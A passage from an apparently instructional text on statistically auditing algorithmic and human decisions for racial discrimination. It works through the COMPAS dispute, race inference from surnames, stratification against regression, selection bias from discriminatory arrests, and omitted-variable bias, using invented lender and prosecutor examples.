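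Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on slightly different data and got a similar coefficient, 0.521, but they rejected ProPublica's interpretation, mainly because of age. The median age in Broward County was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. If a regression adjusts badly for age, some of the effect of age will show up in the coefficient for race.

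Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's age term as linear, but the regression they reprint uses age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Their objection still holds, because bands can also fail to control fully for age. For example, the regression treats a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old as the same age. The regression also includes whether the person reoffended within two years, which nobody could have known when COMPAS produced the score.

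To find out how COMPAS uses age, the researchers looked for people whose score should depend on almost nothing else. According to Northpointe's documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. Someone with no criminal history, a first arrest at their current age and the lowest-risk answer to every other question should therefore have the lowest possible score for that age. The researchers plotted everyone's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points. The edge was curved, although the formula described in Northpointe's documentation would make it straight, because each extra year lowers the score by the same amount. The general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

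The edge could also curve because the data contain more young people, and larger groups tend to include more extreme scores. The researchers limited each age to at most 150 people and got nearly the same curve.

They then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from recorded criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the error only slightly. For the general score, it fell from 0.572 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 with their best-performing method. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are held fixed.

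The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, because adding race to a model may improve its predictions only slightly even when the racial gap in scores is substantial. If half of the defendants were Black, race were unrelated to the other inputs, and Black defendants scored 0.2 points higher on average, adding race to the linear model would reduce its error from 0.572 to about 0.563. That is almost exactly the improvement the researchers observed. On their curve, 0.2 points corresponds to a difference of between three and four years in age for someone in their twenties.

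The reconstruction also depends on there being people at most ages who gave the safest possible answers. The researchers could check this for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but not for work, education or substance abuse. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses about the formula. They make a related criticism of Tan and colleagues, whose mimic model also gave Black defendants higher risk than actual reoffending seemed to warrant. If age is correlated with unrecorded questionnaire answers, the mimic will use age as a substitute for them and misstate how COMPAS treats age, and the same can happen with race.

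ProPublica's regression therefore established an adjusted gap, which Rudin and colleagues reproduced. It did not establish that COMPAS responds to race itself, and Northpointe's published formula has no term for race. The gap may come from poorly measured age, from answers about work and drug use, or from both. Rudin and colleagues made a good case that COMPAS treats age nonlinearly and that the available data cannot settle the role of race, but they did not show that the adjusted gap would vanish with better data.

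Rudin and colleagues found that recorded criminal history predicted the remainder of the COMPAS score surprisingly badly, which fits the large mimic error that Tan and colleagues found. Missing answers are an obvious explanation, but probably not the only one. Rudin and colleagues identified a man with 40 prior charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest score for violent risk. If missing answers can only add to a score, as the documentation implies, they cannot explain one that looks too low. Someone may have entered his history incorrectly, in which case the criminal record in the log is not the input that COMPAS received.

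ProPublica also compared error rates, which did not depend on the regression. COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Rudin and colleagues replied that a rule predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and nobody else, also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, by about 10 percentage points. So a system can produce unequal error rates by using age alone, and whether it should use age is a question about the unjustified gap.

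### When the log lacks race

Sometimes the log holds every input but not people's race. Auditors in the United States often estimate it from names and addresses, most commonly with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts that share for where the person lives:

P(race | name, place) is proportional to P(race | name) × P(place | race)

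Suppose everyone is either Black or white, and half of the people with a certain surname are Black. If a neighborhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black people and 1 in every 10,000 white people, the odds that a resident with that surname is Black are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

An auditor can turn these probabilities into labels by counting everyone above 50 percent as Black, or use them as weights, so that this resident counts as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. Both methods can give badly wrong results, even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose two areas have 300 applicants each. One has 200 Black applicants and 100 white applicants, and the other has the reverse. Names give no further information about race.

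| How the lender decides | True raw gap | Estimate using weights | Estimate using labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies 60% in the mostly Black area and 30% in the other, whatever the applicant's race | 10 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| Denies 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants in both areas | 20 points | 2 points | 7 points |

Weighting people by their estimated probability of belonging to each race gives the right answer when the lender treats neighbors alike. But the method assigns the same probability to everyone in an area, so most of the gap disappears from the estimate if the lender treats Black and white neighbors differently. An auditor who relies on estimated race may therefore miss the most direct kind of discrimination.

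If only some labels are missing, the auditor can calculate the range of possible gaps without guessing anyone's race. In an earlier version of the invented lender's log, 200 denied applicants had no recorded race. The raw gap is 17 percentage points if all of them were Black and 3.5 if all of them were white, so the true gap must be between those figures. Dropping the 200 applicants would hide that uncertainty.

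New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit comparing results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The city's guidance does not let auditors use inferred race, so they leave people of unknown race out of the calculation, and the employer must publish how many there were. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, although an employer without one may have decided that the law did not apply to its software.

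To work out the range, a reader needs to know both the number of unlabeled people and how the tool treated them. If the invented lender reported only that 200 applicants had no recorded race, some or all of them might have been approved, and the raw gap could be anywhere from 17 points against Black applicants to 3 points in their favor.

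## Estimate the adjusted gap by stratification or regression

After identifying which inputs are in the log, an auditor compares people who are alike on those inputs. Gaebler and colleagues did this for charging decisions using stratification and regression. Both methods work on any log that records race, but they can give different figures for the same log.

### Stratification

To stratify, the analyst sorts the cases into groups that match on every recorded factor. One group might be everyone arrested for burglary who had two prior arrests and no weapon. Within each group the analyst subtracts the white charging rate from the Black charging rate, then averages these differences in proportion to the size of the groups:

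Δ = Σₓ (nₓ / n) × [r_b(x) − r_w(x)]

Here x is a group, nₓ is the number of cases in it, n is the number of cases in the whole log, and r_b(x) and r_w(x) are the group's charging rates for Black and white people. The invented lender's log records only one factor, credit band, which divides the cases into two groups. For the lender, the rates are denial rates.

| Credit band | Share of all applicants | Black denial rate | White denial rate | Difference | Share × difference |
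|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
| High | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 6 points |

The last column adds up to the 6-point adjusted gap found earlier. A different year's applicants would produce a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies for that reason:

SE = √( Σₓ (nₓ / n)² × [ r_b(x)(1 − r_b(x)) / n_b(x) + r_w(x)(1 − r_w(x)) / n_w(x) ] )

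where n_b(x) and n_w(x) are the numbers of Black and white people in the group. The low band adds nothing because the lender denied everyone in it. The high band adds 0.6² × (0.3 × 0.7 / 500 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,300), or about 0.0002, and the square root of that is 0.014. The standard error is thus 1.4 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 8.7 points. It allows for chance and nothing else. With ten times as many applications the interval would tighten around 6 points, although the direct effect of race at this lender is zero.

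The formula is unreliable when a group has few people. In the county that Gaebler and colleagues studied, police arrested 12 Black people and one white person for kidnapping. The white charging rate for kidnapping must therefore be 0 or 100 percent. Either way, r_w(1 − r_w) is zero, so the formula assigns no uncertainty to a rate based on a single arrest.

Groups with few cases are hard to avoid. The summary table for the county lists 18 types of offense, 11 levels of prior arrests, 6 levels of prior convictions, and whether a weapon was involved. That makes 2,376 possible combinations for about 26,000 cases, an average of 11 cases each, before the analyst considers where or when the incident happened. Many combinations will contain people of only one race or nobody at all.

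### Regression

Regression copes with thin groups by assuming that each factor works the same way throughout the log. Gaebler and colleagues use a linear probability model:

Pr(charged) = β₀ + β₁ × Black + β₂ × (prior arrests) + β₃ × (weapon) + …

The variable "Black" is 1 if the file describes the person as Black and 0 if it describes the person as white. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The race coefficient β₁ is the adjusted gap. If it is 0.05, the predicted chance of a charge is 5 percentage points higher for a Black person than for a white person with the same recorded factors. ProPublica's COMPAS coefficient is on a different scale because that regression modeled odds.

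A linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, which is one reason many analysts prefer logistic regression. Gaebler and colleagues chose the linear model because its coefficients are easier to interpret.

### When the two methods disagree

The model above has a single race coefficient, which constrains the racial gap to be the same in every group. At the invented lender, the gap is 10 points in the high band and zero in the low band. A regression of denial on race and credit band gives 5.5 points, while stratification gives 6, although both methods use the same two comparisons.

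The difference comes from the weights. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024) explain in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* that regression weights each group by its size multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the Black share of the group. That product is largest when a group is evenly split, because such a group provides the most information about the difference between the races. The low band is 42 percent Black and the high band 28 percent, so regression gives the high band 55 percent of the weight instead of 60 percent, its share by size.

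When one race is much less common, the coefficient mostly describes that race's cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example from job advertisements, 13 percent of which were for remote jobs. In a regression of pay on remote work, 81 percent of the weight fell on the pay difference for the remote jobs. The effect is milder in the lender's log. The gap averages 5 points when the bands are weighted by their number of Black applicants and 6.5 points when they are weighted by their number of white applicants. The regression estimate of 5.5 points puts about 65 percent of the weight on the first average, though only a third of the applicants are Black.

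An error of half a point would rarely change an audit's conclusion, but the error can be much larger. Hazlett and Shinkre simulated seven equally common groups in which a treatment had effects ranging from −9 to 9, with a true average of zero. In the three groups with negative effects, 10 percent of people received the treatment, compared with half of the people in the other four. Ordinary regression gave an average effect of about 2 over 500 simulated datasets.

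Their remedy is to add interactions, which are terms that let the racial gap vary with the other factors, and then average the resulting gaps over everyone in the log. In the simulation this reduced the average error to 0.005 and made the estimates only about 5 percent more variable. At the lender, an interaction between race and credit band gives gaps of 10 points in the high band, zero in the low band and 6 points overall, the same as stratification. The two methods match exactly whenever every group has its own term and its own interaction, but a regression with that many terms has the same trouble with groups that have few records.

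Interactions do not help if the model has the wrong shape. Suppose a race-blind lender records exact credit scores and denies everyone with a score of 600:

| Credit score | Black applicants | White applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 200 | All denied |
| 650 | 100 | 400 | All approved |
| 700 | 150 | 200 | All approved |
| Denial rate | 37.5% | 25% | |

Stratifying by score gives an adjusted gap of zero. A regression that enters the score as a straight line gives 12.5 points, the whole raw gap. Both races have an average score of 650, so a straight-line adjustment for score doesn't change the gap. Letting the slope differ by race still gives 12.5. The error disappears only if the auditor gives each score its own term or uses another model that can fit a sudden drop. The COMPAS dispute over age was partly about this problem, which is serious for audits of AI systems because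 many of those systems use cutoffs.

An auditor with few factors and many cases should stratify. With many factors, regression is usually unavoidable, and the auditor should check whether the race coefficient changes after adding interactions and nonlinear terms.

### What makes the estimate a direct effect of race

Stratification and regression both estimate the adjusted gap. Gaebler and colleagues prove that the stratified estimate also converges to the direct effect of race if two conditions hold.

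Subset ignorability means that, among the cases that reached the decider, race is unrelated to how each case would be decided under either race, once the recorded factors are held fixed. In symbols:

Y(z) ⫫ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w

Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, X stands for the recorded factors, and ⫫ means "is independent of". Y(b), Y(w) and M = 1 mean the same as in the formula for the direct effect.

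Subset ignorability can hold even if the prosecutor discriminates. Suppose the prosecutor would charge 60 percent of the people in some group if their files said "Black" and 40 percent if their files said "white". Subset ignorability requires both percentages to apply to the people whose files actually say "Black" and also to the people whose files say "white".

Overlap means that every combination of recorded factors has a chance of occurring in both racial groups:

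Pr(Z = z | X = x, M = 1) > 0, for both races and every x that occurs

The proof is short:

1. The average of Y(b) over all arrested people equals the average of Y(b) within each group, weighted by the size of the group.
2. Under subset ignorability, the people described as Black in a group have the same average Y(b) as the whole group. Overlap ensures that such people exist.
3. For someone the prosecutor perceived as Black, Y(b) is simply the decision the prosecutor made. The Black charging rate in the group therefore estimates the average Y(b) for everyone in it.
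4. The same reasoning gives the average Y(w) from the white charging rate. As the number of cases grows, the observed rates and group sizes approach their true values, and Δ approaches the direct effect.

The invented lender's log satisfies overlap but not subset ignorability, because in the high band the rule would deny 30 percent of the Black applicants and 20 percent of the white applicants regardless of the race stated on their applications. If the log also recorded reserves, the auditor could split the high band into applicants with low reserves, all of whom the rule denies, and applicants with ample reserves, all of whom it approves. The adjusted gap would then be zero, which matches the direct effect.

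The auditor can't confirm subset ignorability from the log, because the log never contains both Y(b) and Y(w) for the same case. The auditor has to argue for the assumption based on what the decider saw.

### Check overlap with estimated probabilities of race

Overlap, by contrast, can be checked in the data. The usual method is to predict race from the recorded factors and look at the predicted probabilities, called propensity scores. At the invented lender, 42 percent of applicants in the low band and 28 percent in the high band are Black, so both bands offer plenty of comparisons. A probability near 0 or 1 means that almost all cases of that kind involve people of one race. In the county, for example, a person arrested for kidnapping has a 92 percent probability of being Black, based on offense type alone.

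For the county, Gaebler and colleagues predicted race with a logistic regression that drops weak predictors (a lasso), then plotted the predicted probabilities separately for Black and white people. The great majority of the probabilities were far from 0 and 1, so they kept all the cases. Such a model can miss that everyone with a rare combination of characteristics is of one race, so an auditor should also count the people of each race in the groups that matter most.

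Each factor the auditor adds makes subset ignorability more plausible, because an important factor is less likely to be missing, but it weakens overlap by splitting the data into smaller groups. A factor that nearly identifies race, such as an exact address in a segregated city, can leave almost no people of different races to compare within each group.

When overlap fails, the auditor can restrict the analysis to the kinds of cases that occur in both races, but the estimate then applies only to those cases. Suppose the invented lender had also received applications from 300 Black people with no credit file and denied them all, while no white person without a credit file applied. Excluding these 300 leaves the adjusted gap at 6 points, but that figure covers only 3,000 of the 3,300 applicants. The gap over all 3,300 would be 5.5 points if the lender would also have denied white applicants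 without a credit file, and 14.5 points if it would have approved them. The auditor cannot tell from the log which is true, and the excluded applicants may be the ones with the strongest complaint.

Regression can make a similar restriction without the auditor noticing. *Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?* (2024) points out that if every group has its own term, a group with only one race gets a weight of zero. If the factors enter as separate linear terms, the model instead extrapolates from other groups to estimate how the missing race would have fared.

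### The county's charging decisions

Gaebler and colleagues applied the regression to the county's felony arrests between 2013 and 2019. The race analysis covers 25,918 cases, 14,686 with a Black arrestee and 11,232 with a non-Hispanic white one. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the Black arrestees and 50 percent of the white arrestees, so the raw gap was about 1 percentage point.

Nearly equal rates could still hide unequal treatment, because the two groups' cases differed. About 40 percent of the Black arrestees had no prior arrests, compared with 51 percent of the white arrestees. Robbery accounted for 10 percent of arrests of Black people and 5 percent of arrests of white people, while white arrestees' cases more often involved a weapon. The regression adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offenses, the time and place of the incident, weapons, gang involvement, whether a victim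 was elderly, and whether body-camera footage existed.

The race coefficient was −0.008, with a 95 percent interval from −0.018 to 0.002. Prosecutors charged Black arrestees 0.8 percentage points less often than white arrestees with similar recorded cases, and the data are compatible with anything from 1.8 points less often to 0.2 points more often. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that the two rates were similar.

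The same method did detect a difference by gender. Across 34,871 cases, prosecutors charged 51 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Adjustment reduced that gap to 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.7.

The reliability of the race estimate depends on what the records leave out. The model predicts charging well, ranking a charged case above an uncharged one 86 percent of the time. This does not establish subset ignorability, because an omitted factor that improves the predictions only a little can still differ by race. Prosecutors also saw forensic evidence that the data lack, so Gaebler and colleagues accept that subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly, and they follow the estimate with a sensitivity analysis.

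The regression also has no interactions with race, so −0.008 is an average of the gaps across different kinds of cases, weighted by the regression. Based on offense type alone, a robbery case gets about 80 percent as much weight as an assault case, because robbery arrests are less evenly split by race. More importantly, a small average could combine harsher treatment of Black people for some offenses with more lenient treatment for others.

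Two experiments make the county result more credible, and neither depends on having the whole case file. Robertson and colleagues surveyed prosecutors and found no racial bias in charging, and a field trial by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found little. But both took place elsewhere, and results differ between jurisdictions. Gaebler and colleagues also cite a study by Rehavi and Starr of nearly 40,000 people in the federal system, which found that prosecutors' use of charges with mandatory minimum sentences was a main cause of the difference between Black and white people's sentences.

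### Do discriminatory arrests spoil the comparison?

The county's data include only people who were arrested. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that such records can mislead even an analyst who has dealt with ordinary omitted-variable bias. They study police use of force. Suppose officers stop white people only when they see a serious crime such as an assault, but stop Black and Hispanic people whatever they are doing. The white people in the stop records will then be more dangerous on average, so officers will use force against a larger share of them, and the records will seem to show bias against white people.

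Knox and colleagues divide encounters into four kinds by whom officers would stop: anyone, only a minority civilian, only a white civilian, or nobody. Recorded stops of minority civilians mix the first two kinds, while those of white civilians mix the first and the third, though the third may be very rare. Nobody can tell from the record of a minority civilian's stop whether officers would have let a white person go.

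They reanalyzed stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored selection implied that officers had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias, while the corrected estimate was about 56,000. With the correction, the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory rose from 10 to 39 percent. The corrected figures cover more than the decision to use force, because they include force against people whom officers would not have stopped had those people been white.

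Gaebler and colleagues reply that the officer and the prosecutor are separate deciders who perceive a person's race at different times. The officer's perception may affect the arrest, but the prosecutor's cannot, because it comes after the arrest. For the prosecutor's decision, a discriminatory arrest is part of the background, like a person's criminal history. It distorts the estimate only if it makes the Black and white cases differ in some way that affects charging and that the analyst cannot see.

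In a hypothetical example, officers meet 200 Black and 200 white people. Half of each group has committed a serious offense and the other half a minor one. The officers arrest everyone who committed a serious offense. Of those who committed a minor offense, they arrest all 100 Black people but only 20 of the 100 white people. A prosecutor then charges 80 percent of the serious cases and 20 percent of the minor ones, without considering race.

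| Offense in the report | Black arrestees charged | White arrestees charged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Minor | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |

An analyst without the reports would find that the prosecutor charged Black people 20 points less often, which is the illusion Knox and colleagues describe. An analyst with the reports would compare similar cases and correctly find no direct effect. If the officers had arrested no white minor offenders, overlap would fail, and even with the reports an analyst could not tell how the prosecutor would have treated one.

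In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, a rejoinder to an early draft of the charging study, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) call subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition. They prove that, even if race were as good as random when officers first meet people, the condition would require the mix of cases in the minority records to have exactly the same potential for force as the mix in the white records. If officers never single out white people, force would have to be equally likely in encounters over jaywalking and over assault. When the groups also differ from the start, the bias from selection would have to exactly cancel the bias from omitted variables. They see no reason to expect such a coincidence.

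For charging, there can be a reason that doesn't require two errors to cancel. In the example, the mixtures differ (50 percent against 70 percent), but the charging rates match within each type of report because the prosecutor knows only what the report contains about the offense. Knox and colleagues accept that the bias disappears if no unrecorded factor influences both the detention and the later decision. They doubt that this ever holds for police force, since the same officer's suspicion prompts both the stop and the violence, and no form adequately records that suspicion. Gaebler and colleagues agree that decisions by a single officer are hard to study this way.

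Gaebler and colleagues prove that the assumptions in the first Knox article are sufficient but not necessary for estimating the direct effect. Knox and colleagues concede that their use of "necessary" could mislead out of context.

The objection is therefore much weaker against charging studies than against studies of police force, provided that the analyst has what the prosecutor read. If the report is missing, the objection applies in full. Similarly, in an audit, a biased earlier step does not invalidate an estimate of what the system did with its inputs, but it can make an unlogged input differ by race.

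### What the reply leaves unmeasured

The reply does not apply to the total effect, which includes the effect through arrests. In the example, the prosecutor would have charged 200 of the 400 people if officers had perceived them all as Black and 168 if officers had perceived them all as white, a total effect of 8 percentage points. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, decline to use the direct effect because it may understate discrimination when the earlier decision depends strongly on race.

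For example, the county's prosecutors charged 46 percent of 1,637 drug possession cases, at nearly the same rate for Black and white people. Yet 62 percent of the 748 people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. The charging data cannot show how much of that imbalance comes from discriminatory arrests.

To measure the total effect, an analyst needs to know about the people whom the police let go. For traffic stops, *Post-treatment problems* (2025) lists the number of all encounters with minority drivers among the data required, in addition to the number of stops. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, propose a ratio that requires only the racial mix of those encounters. Applied to the invented arrests, it multiplies three figures:

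- the Black charging rate divided by the white one, 50/70
- the number of Black arrestees divided by the number of white arrestees, 200/120
- the number of white people the officers met divided by the number of Black people they met, 200/200

The product is 1.19, so being perceived as Black raises the risk of a charge by 19 percent, which matches the ratio of 200 charges to 168. The result depends on the third figure, which reflects the racial mix of the people the officers met, and arrest records don't contain that information. If an analyst wrongly assumed that 60 percent of those people were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.79, and being perceived as Black would appear to lower the risk of a charge. Zhao and colleagues estimated the racial mix from the census. Huang and colleagues used cell phone location data instead, because people spend much of the day outside the precinct where they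 live, and their estimates for New York changed substantially.

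## Work out when the estimate is biased, and in which direction

A missing input biases an estimate of the direct effect of race only if, among people with the same logged inputs, it changes some decisions and its distribution differs by race. If either condition fails, the auditor doesn't need that input for the estimate.

The invented lender's rule denies everyone in the low credit band, so differences in reserves between Black and white applicants there don't affect the estimate. In the high band, low reserves always lead to denial and are 10 percentage points more common among Black applicants. This produces an adjusted gap of 10 points, although the direct effect is zero. If 20 percent of each group in the high band had low reserves, the gap would disappear, even though the log would still omit the reason for every denial in that band.

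The missing reserves can bias the estimate only if reserves still differ by race among applicants in the same band. Black applicants might have lower reserves overall only because more of them are in the low band. Comparing applicants within bands would then remove the difference, and the missing reserves would cause no bias.

### The formula

For a linear regression, the size of the bias follows from two equations. The first describes the decision, with U as the unlogged input:

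decision = a + τ × Black + γ × U + (terms for the logged inputs)

Here τ is the direct effect of race, and γ is how much the chance of the decision changes when U rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. The other equation describes how U differs by race among people with the same logged inputs:

U = c + δ × Black + (terms for the logged inputs)

An auditor without U in effect substitutes the second equation into the first. The coefficient on race then becomes τ + γδ, so

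bias = γ × δ

The bias equals the omitted input's effect on the decision multiplied by the racial difference in that input. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) give the mnemonic "impact times its imbalance" in *Making sense of sensitivity*. In the lender's high band, the impact is 1, because the input makes denial certain, and the imbalance is 0.10, so the bias is 10 percentage points.

With least squares, γδ is exactly how much the race coefficient would change if the auditor added U to the regression. This holds even if U's relationship to race and the logged inputs is nonlinear. But the new coefficient may still not be the direct effect of race, because other inputs may be missing.

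Some factors meet both conditions but still don't belong in the comparison. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives the example of mediators, through which a cause has its effect. The incident report is a mediator in the total effect of race on charging, because the officer's perception of race can change what the officer writes. Adjusting for the report would remove part of that effect. The report is not a mediator in the direct effect of race on the prosecutor's decision, because the officer finishes it before the prosecutor perceives anyone's race.

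### The signs

Researchers often reason about the direction of the bias without knowing its size. Strezhnev (2026) uses the phrase "sign the bias" for this in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*. The table applies to decisions that hurt the person, such as a denial or a criminal charge. "Too high" means the estimate is shifted toward harsher treatment of Black people.

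| Effect of the missing input on the chance of a denial or charge | Input more common among Black people | Input equally common | Input more common among white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Too high | No bias | Too low |
| None | No bias | No bias | No bias |
| Lowers it | Too low | No bias | Too high |

An estimate that is too high can understate discrimination or get its direction wrong. Suppose a lender denies Black applicants 3 percentage points less often because of their race. If the bias is +2 points, the audit will report that the lender denies them only 1 point less often, which understates the favoritism. If the bias is +4 points, the audit will wrongly report that the lender denies them 1 point more often.

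An auditor needs to know which racial group's cases have more of the missing factor and whether that factor raises or lowers the chance of the decision. The second is easy to overlook. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of witness statements that are missing from the data and are more common in white people's cases. If those statements mostly identify the suspect, they raise the chance of a charge, and the estimate without them is too low. If they mostly provide alibis, they lower that chance, and the estimate is too high.

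### Several missing inputs

When several inputs are missing, their biases add up:

bias = γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂ + …

Suppose a lender's log lacks two inputs. Low reserves raise the chance of denial by 20 percentage points and are 10 points more common among Black applicants, which adds 2 points to the estimate. A recent job change raises the chance of denial by 30 points and is 5 points more common among white applicants, which subtracts 1.5 points. The total bias is 0.5 points. If job changes were instead 5 points more common among Black applicants, the total would be 3.5 points.

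In the version where the biases offset each other, an auditor who obtained the reserves and adjusted for them would make the estimate worse, changing the bias from +0.5 to about −1.5 points. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, work out when this happens in a linear model with two unrelated factors. If the biases have opposite signs, adjusting for one factor increases the total error when the remaining bias is more than half as large as the one removed.

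Adjusting for a logged input can also magnify the bias from an input that is still missing, even if nothing was offsetting it. In the same model, the remaining bias grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the logged input and race. At a correlation of 0.5 the remaining bias grows by a third, and at 0.9 it grows more than fivefold. Once the comparison holds the logged input fixed, less of the variation in race is left, and the missing input accounts for a larger share of it.

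In a city with two neighborhoods of equal size, one 90 percent Black and the other 90 percent white, the correlation between neighborhood and race is 0.8. Adjusting for neighborhood would then multiply the bias from a missing input unrelated to neighborhood by 2.8. Reserves are probably related to neighborhood, in which case the adjustment also removes some of the racial difference in reserves. But Steiner and Kim show that even a high correlation between the logged and missing factors doesn't guarantee that the total bias falls.

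Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2018), in *Omitted Variables, Countervailing Effects, and the Possibility of Overadjustment*, also find that adjusting for one of two offsetting factors can increase the bias. They write that the conditions for this "are not rare in actual data", and that neither balance tests nor sensitivity analysis protects against it. Recovering every input the system used removes the bias, but recovering only some of them may not reduce it.

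### The charging simulation by hand

The simulated prosecutors in the charging study illustrate the formula in a case where the true answer is known. Gaebler and colleagues published the probabilities they used, so anyone can repeat the calculation for the analyst who lacks the incident report.

In the simulation, police encounter people who may be dealing drugs. Officers see a drug transaction in 30 percent of encounters with white people and 20 percent of encounters with Black people. They arrest a white person 40 percent of the time if they saw a transaction and 10 percent of the time if they didn't. Both probabilities are 20 points higher for Black people, which is the amount of discrimination in arrests assumed here. The officer's report on a white arrestee describes a transaction 80 percent of the time if there was one and 20 percent if there wasn't. Both figures are 10 points higher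 for Black arrestees, because the reports are biased too.

The prosecutor charges a white person with no drug conviction and no incriminating report 20 percent of the time. A past conviction adds 40 percentage points, an incriminating report adds 20, and being Black adds 20, which is the direct effect the analyst is trying to estimate.

Of every 1,000 white people, officers arrest 120 whom they saw dealing and 70 whom they did not, so 63.2 percent of white arrestees were seen dealing. The share of white arrestees with an incriminating report is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.632, or 57.9 percent. Of every 1,000 Black people, officers arrest 120 whom they saw dealing and 240 whom they did not, so a third of Black arrestees were seen dealing. The share of Black arrestees with an incriminating report is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.333, or 50.0 percent.

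The report is therefore 7.9 percentage points less common among Black arrestees, and it adds 0.20 to the chance of a charge. The bias is 0.20 × −0.079, or about −0.016, so the analyst's estimate will average about 0.184 instead of 0.20. Adjusting for criminal history doesn't change this, because in the simulation past convictions affect neither arrests nor reports.

| | White arrestees | Black arrestees, arrest discrimination of 0.20 | Black arrestees, arrest discrimination of 0.40 |
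|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested after being seen dealing, per 1,000 people | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| Other arrests, per 1,000 people | 70 | 240 | 400 |
| Share of arrestees seen dealing | 63.2% | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| Share with an incriminating report | 57.9% | 50.0% | 47.1% |
| Bias in the estimate | | −0.016 | −0.022 |
| Average estimate (true effect 0.20) | | 0.184 | 0.178 |

So when the police discriminate more, the prosecutor looks less discriminatory, for the same reason as in the earlier example of arrests for minor offenses.

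The slanted reports bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If officers had seen 30 percent of people of both races dealing, 57.7 percent of Black arrestees would have had an incriminating report at the lower arrest setting, compared with 57.9 percent of white arrestees. The effects of the two kinds of police discrimination on the estimate would nearly cancel, and the analyst would get almost the right answer without the report.

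A strong enough slant would change the sign of the bias. If the slant were 20 points instead of 10, and the difference in behavior stayed the same, 60 percent of Black arrestees would have an incriminating report. The bias would be 0.20 × 0.021, or about +0.004, and the analyst would attribute a small part of the officers' effect to the prosecutor. If the original rates were reversed, with the report in 57.9 percent of Black people's cases and 50.0 percent of white people's, the bias would be +0.016 and the estimate would be 0.216. If the direct effect were zero, as it is for a race-blind system, the estimate would consist entirely of bias.

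### Why a larger log does not help

Gaebler and colleagues ran the simulation at five levels of discrimination in arrests and five in charging, from 0.20 to 0.40. For each of the 25 combinations, they generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people and analyzed each by stratification and by regression. When the analysis omitted the report, the average estimate was below the true effect in all 25 combinations. The hand calculation works only for a charging effect of 0.20, because at higher settings the published figures imply probabilities above 100 percent for some Black arrestees.

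With the report, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect 94 to 96 percent of the time, as they should, but without it they did so only 1 to 30 percent of the time, depending on the settings.

That is a poor record for a bias of roughly 2 points in an effect of at least 20. The intervals fail so often because the datasets are large. At the lowest settings, a dataset contains about 24,100 arrests, and the standard error of the stratified estimate is about 0.6 points. The interval therefore extends only 1.2 points on either side of an estimate that is, on average, 1.6 points too low. The same formulas show what happens with other sample sizes:

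| People police encounter | Arrests | Standard error | Chance that the interval contains the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 241 | 5.9 points | 94% |
| 10,000 | 2,410 | 1.9 points | 87% |
| 100,000 | 24,100 | 0.6 points | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 241,000 | 0.2 points | Practically zero |

The bias is 1.6 points in every row. The small study looks reliable only because its interval is wide enough to include almost any value, while the largest study gives a precise but wrong estimate. The bias formula doesn't include the number of cases, and Cinelli and Hazlett likewise call an estimate's robustness to missing factors "impervious to sample size considerations".

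An analyst who reported 18.4 points instead of 20 would still correctly conclude that the prosecutor discriminated. But the estimate from the real county, based on about 26,000 cases, was −0.8 points. If a missing input had biased that estimate by the same −1.6 points, the true effect would be 0.8 points in the other direction.

### Logistic regression does not follow the table of signs

Many audits use logistic regression, which models the odds of a decision (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The linear formula doesn't apply to the race coefficient in such a model. Dietrich (2003), in *Under-specified Models and Detection of Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, summarizes earlier work by Lung-Fei Lee showing that omitting a factor can change this coefficient even when the factor is equally common in both groups.

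In the following example, half of the applicants of each race have some unrecorded problem with their application:

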